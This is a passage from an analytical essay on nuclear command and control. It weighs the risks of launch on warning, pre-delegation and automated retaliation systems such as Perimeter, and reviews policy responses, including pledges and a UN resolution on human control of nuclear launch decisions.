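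The result for Members of Parliament is the hardest to interpret. They were less willing to defy Russia when its threat was automated, but they didn't think Russia was any more likely to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or that they expected an automated threat to be a better excuse for backing down. The result could also be due to chance, since at least one of three independent comparisons would produce a difference this strong about 6 percent of the time if automation had no effect.

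These experiments are not direct evidence about decapitation. In them, Putin's threat protects a conquest, whereas Perimeter is meant to punish an attack on Russia. Schwartz and Horowitz leave open for later research whether automation would also help in longer-term deterrence. Their respondents also knew the system was switched on, which a real government would struggle to confirm. In a later essay, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) point out that no state would share its source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it, and that states have an incentive to bluff.

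The results give reason to worry that a ruler losing a conventional war could announce such a system to frighten his opponents into stopping, even if his command system was perfectly safe.

### How each answer can fail

| Answer | Main failure | On record | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | A leader fires because of a false alarm | False alarms, including those of 1979 and 1983 | A leader believing one and firing |
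| Pre-delegation | An officer fires by mistake or without permission | Loosely worded American orders; Iranian units reportedly attacking Oman with conventional weapons | An officer doing this with a nuclear weapon |
| Automated retaliation | The system fires on a false trigger, hits the wrong country or starts an exchange nobody can stop | Software failures in airliners and stock markets | All the nuclear cases |

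Launch on warning has the worst documented record, partly because warning systems run every day. On 9 November 1979, the North American air defence command received a false warning of a Soviet missile attack after data from a training exercise got into its live computers. That autumn William Odom, a White House aide, argued for cancelling the option to launch under attack, but his superiors kept it. He wrote in a memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019) that the warning systems were "just not good enough". He added that the American missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos" and that their explosions could destroy other American warheads arriving later.

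On 26 September 1983, the Soviet warning system falsely reported several American missiles. According to an article in War on the Rocks, Stanislav Petrov doubted the warning because it showed suspiciously few missiles and the radars had not picked them up, so he reported a malfunction. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that he decided not to pass on the warning.

A machine could apply Petrov's check against the radars. His other reason for doubting the alarm was that he expected a real American attack to involve more missiles. That is a risky rule for a state that fears decapitation, because an attack meant to kill the Soviet leadership might have used only a few. Fear of such a strike therefore makes small false alarms more dangerous, since officers can no longer dismiss them as too small to be real.

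Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but this is only limited evidence that pre-delegation is safe. American commanders held advance authority from 1959 until at least the late 1980s, if Bruce Blair is right. Even with a 2 percent chance of disaster each year, the arrangement would have had a better than even chance of lasting those thirty years without one. No commander ever faced the situation the orders were written for, a nuclear attack with no contact with Washington. The closest case is the Iranian attack on Oman, and that only counts if the foreign minister told the truth about it.

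The risks of automated retaliation are mostly inferred. There is no public record of Perimeter being triggered falsely, but it is supposed to be off in peacetime. Its sensors can register an explosion without identifying who caused it. Kahn saw the same problem with his hypothetical doomsday machine, which a newly nuclear country might set off. People can also retaliate against the wrong country if their orders are rigid enough. Until 1968, American commanders had instructions to strike both the Soviet Union and China, whichever of them had attacked.

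An exchange between two fully automatic systems would be especially hard to stop. If each had a 0.5 percent chance per year of firing by mistake, and the other responded to that real attack, the chance of war over thirty years would be about 26 percent. The 0.5 percent figure is invented, but the example shows why a government should worry about its enemy's software as well as its own. Schwartz and Horowitz mention the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped out a huge amount of stock market value within minutes. The market recovered, but a bombed city could not recover in the same way. They also warn that hackers might trigger an automated system to start a war between two of the hackers' enemies.

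### Protecting command and waiting

A government can reduce its fear of decapitation without creating a new way to launch. Better-protected command posts and communications can't fire anything themselves, and they have at least one apparent success. The United States retired its command missile in 1991 because secure satellites had replaced it. (The Cold War was also ending, which made the decision easier.)

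Schwartz and Horowitz call stronger retaliatory forces the surest defence against automated threats, and think that states with such forces would be less tempted to automate. The usual objections are cost and delay. Another is that Washington can make its own command system safer, but the temptation to automate in Moscow or Pyongyang depends on how safe leaders there feel. They might see American improvements as preparation to fight a nuclear war, much as Soviet military intelligence saw Directive 59.

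If the command system can survive an attack, leaders can plan to ride it out before retaliating, so a false alarm need not lead to a launch. Robert McNamara held this view strongly as defence secretary. In the early 1960s General Bernard Schriever, who ran the development of Air Force weapons, told him that new warning satellites would make it possible to launch on warning. According to a witness, McNamara was furious and replied that the United States would never do so while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough would survive.

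Harold Brown, who later became defence secretary, made the main argument against ruling out launch on warning. He thought an attack on American missile silos would look risky and unattractive to the Soviet Union if it believed the missiles might launch before its warheads arrived. A firm promise to wait gives up that advantage. Ronald Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 13 took a middle course, under which the United States would not irrevocably "rely on" launch on warning but would leave Soviet planners uncertain about what it might do.

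This posture may be the best compromise for a state with large forces, because the uncertainty deters attack without committing anyone to fire. But it also leaves the missiles on alert, and a president might be tempted to use them in a crisis. George W. Bush and Barack Obama both criticised it but didn't change it.

China has the longest record of planning to retaliate only after absorbing a nuclear attack. It kept its warheads apart from its missiles for decades without suffering such an attack, although nobody can prove that the policy was the reason. Its recent progress toward launch on warning suggests that its leaders may no longer trust delayed retaliation alone.

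Slow decisions leave time to catch false alarms. A panelist at a meeting of more than 60 specialists, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), argued that delay can itself calm a crisis because it gives diplomats time to talk. The specialists also discussed using AI to keep crisis communications working, which would help leaders use that time.

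### Leaving the enemy's leaders and links alone

A state can also reduce its enemy's reason to delegate by not planning to kill that enemy's leaders. Ending a war requires living leaders who can accept a ceasefire and order the crews to stop. In Iran in March 2026, President Pezeshkian told the armed forces to stop attacking neighbouring countries, but missiles kept flying, possibly because the man the forces answered to was dead. If the enemy has a system like Perimeter, sparing its leaders also serves the attacker's interest, because the conditions for launching without them do not arise while they can still give orders.

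One objection to sparing enemy leaders is that they can then order retaliation. A government that threatens leaders personally to deter them, as the United States did with Directive 59 and South Korea does now, would also have to give up that threat. The enemy would have little reason to believe a promise to spare its leaders, because target lists are secret and easy to change. No nuclear state is publicly known to have made such a promise. Sparing leaders therefore looks more useful for ending a war than for reducing the fear that leads to delegation before one.

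If a state separated its nuclear and conventional command systems, sending nuclear orders over their own satellites and cables, an enemy could attack the conventional network without accidentally appearing to prepare a nuclear strike. But the state would have to pay for two systems and tell its enemy which was which, giving an attacker who wanted to disable nuclear command a much shorter list of targets. There is no publicly known case of separation preventing escalation, and it would not protect a leader from a missile aimed at him.

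Nuclear states could instead agree not to attack or hack each other's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. Su and colleagues suggest rules on behaviour rather than limits on technology, since governments are unlikely to give up technology that is useful. They cite two US-Soviet agreements as models, the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea and the 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities. The 1989 agreement covered harmful interference with the other side's command networks, but applied only in peacetime.

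Inspectors can't verify a promise not to hack, and the promise would also have to bind countries without nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues think that if Japan, for example, loses confidence in American protection, it might develop ways to disrupt an enemy's nuclear command. Still, such a promise may be better than none, because a government that finds hostile code in its nuclear network would at least know that the intruder had broken an agreement, and could demand an explanation before assuming that an attack was coming.

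Governments have had more success removing a threatening weapon altogether, as they did with the Pershing II, but inspectors can't confirm that targeting software has been destroyed by watching, as they can with missiles.

### Pledges of human control

Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised that people would stay involved in every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

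Russia has made no comparable pledge. Sergei Karakayev, the general who confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter was operational, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". Su and colleagues quote him as saying that the technology had not been fully studied. He was judging present technology and could revise that judgment.

The United States wanted other countries to endorse human control of nuclear weapons in a 2023 declaration on military AI, but the sentence about it was dropped. Officials from states without nuclear weapons had worried that the sentence might make a *human* decision to use such weapons look legitimate.

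The widest test of support for human control was the vote on the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems and urged nuclear states to publish policies stating that these systems would not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against it, according to a United Nations press release. No nuclear weapon state supported it, as Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*.

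France, Britain and the United States voted against a text that cited their own promises. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the American delegation explained its vote against a companion resolution on military AI in general by saying it feared the resolution could lead to centralized global control of the technology. It may have had the same objection to the nuclear resolution. That resolution was also broader than the Biden-Xi statement, because it covered whole command systems and asked governments to explain how they would keep control. Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, so the vote changed no state's obligations.

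Diplomats made little further progress in 2026. The review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). On 19 October India told a UN committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Schwartz and Horowitz want a binding treaty against automated launch, backed by law in each country. They concede that compliance might be impossible to verify, but think a formal commitment would mean worse consequences for countries that cheat.

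### Why these pledges don't cover pre-delegation

A state can pre-delegate widely and still keep its promise of human control, because an officer with advance authority is a human. Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders would have been compatible with the Biden-Xi statement, and so would Perimeter, if a crew in the bunker really makes the final decision. North Korea could even argue that its "automatic" retaliation is under human control if officers carry out a prepared order, despite the vague condition that triggers it.

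The American pledge of 2022 is narrower in one respect, because it concerns decisions by the president. But it doesn't settle who would make those decisions if the president and his successors were dead or out of contact. A commander acting on old instructions could claim to be carrying out a decision the president had already made.

A ban on automated launch might encourage pre-delegation. A leader who feared decapitation and could no longer rely on a machine would have to protect his command system better or authorize more officers to launch, which is quicker. To prevent this, governments would also have to limit delegation, for example by promising that nobody below a certain rank may order nuclear use. Inspectors could hardly verify that promise either, and if a government named the people who could give the order, its enemy would know whom to kill.
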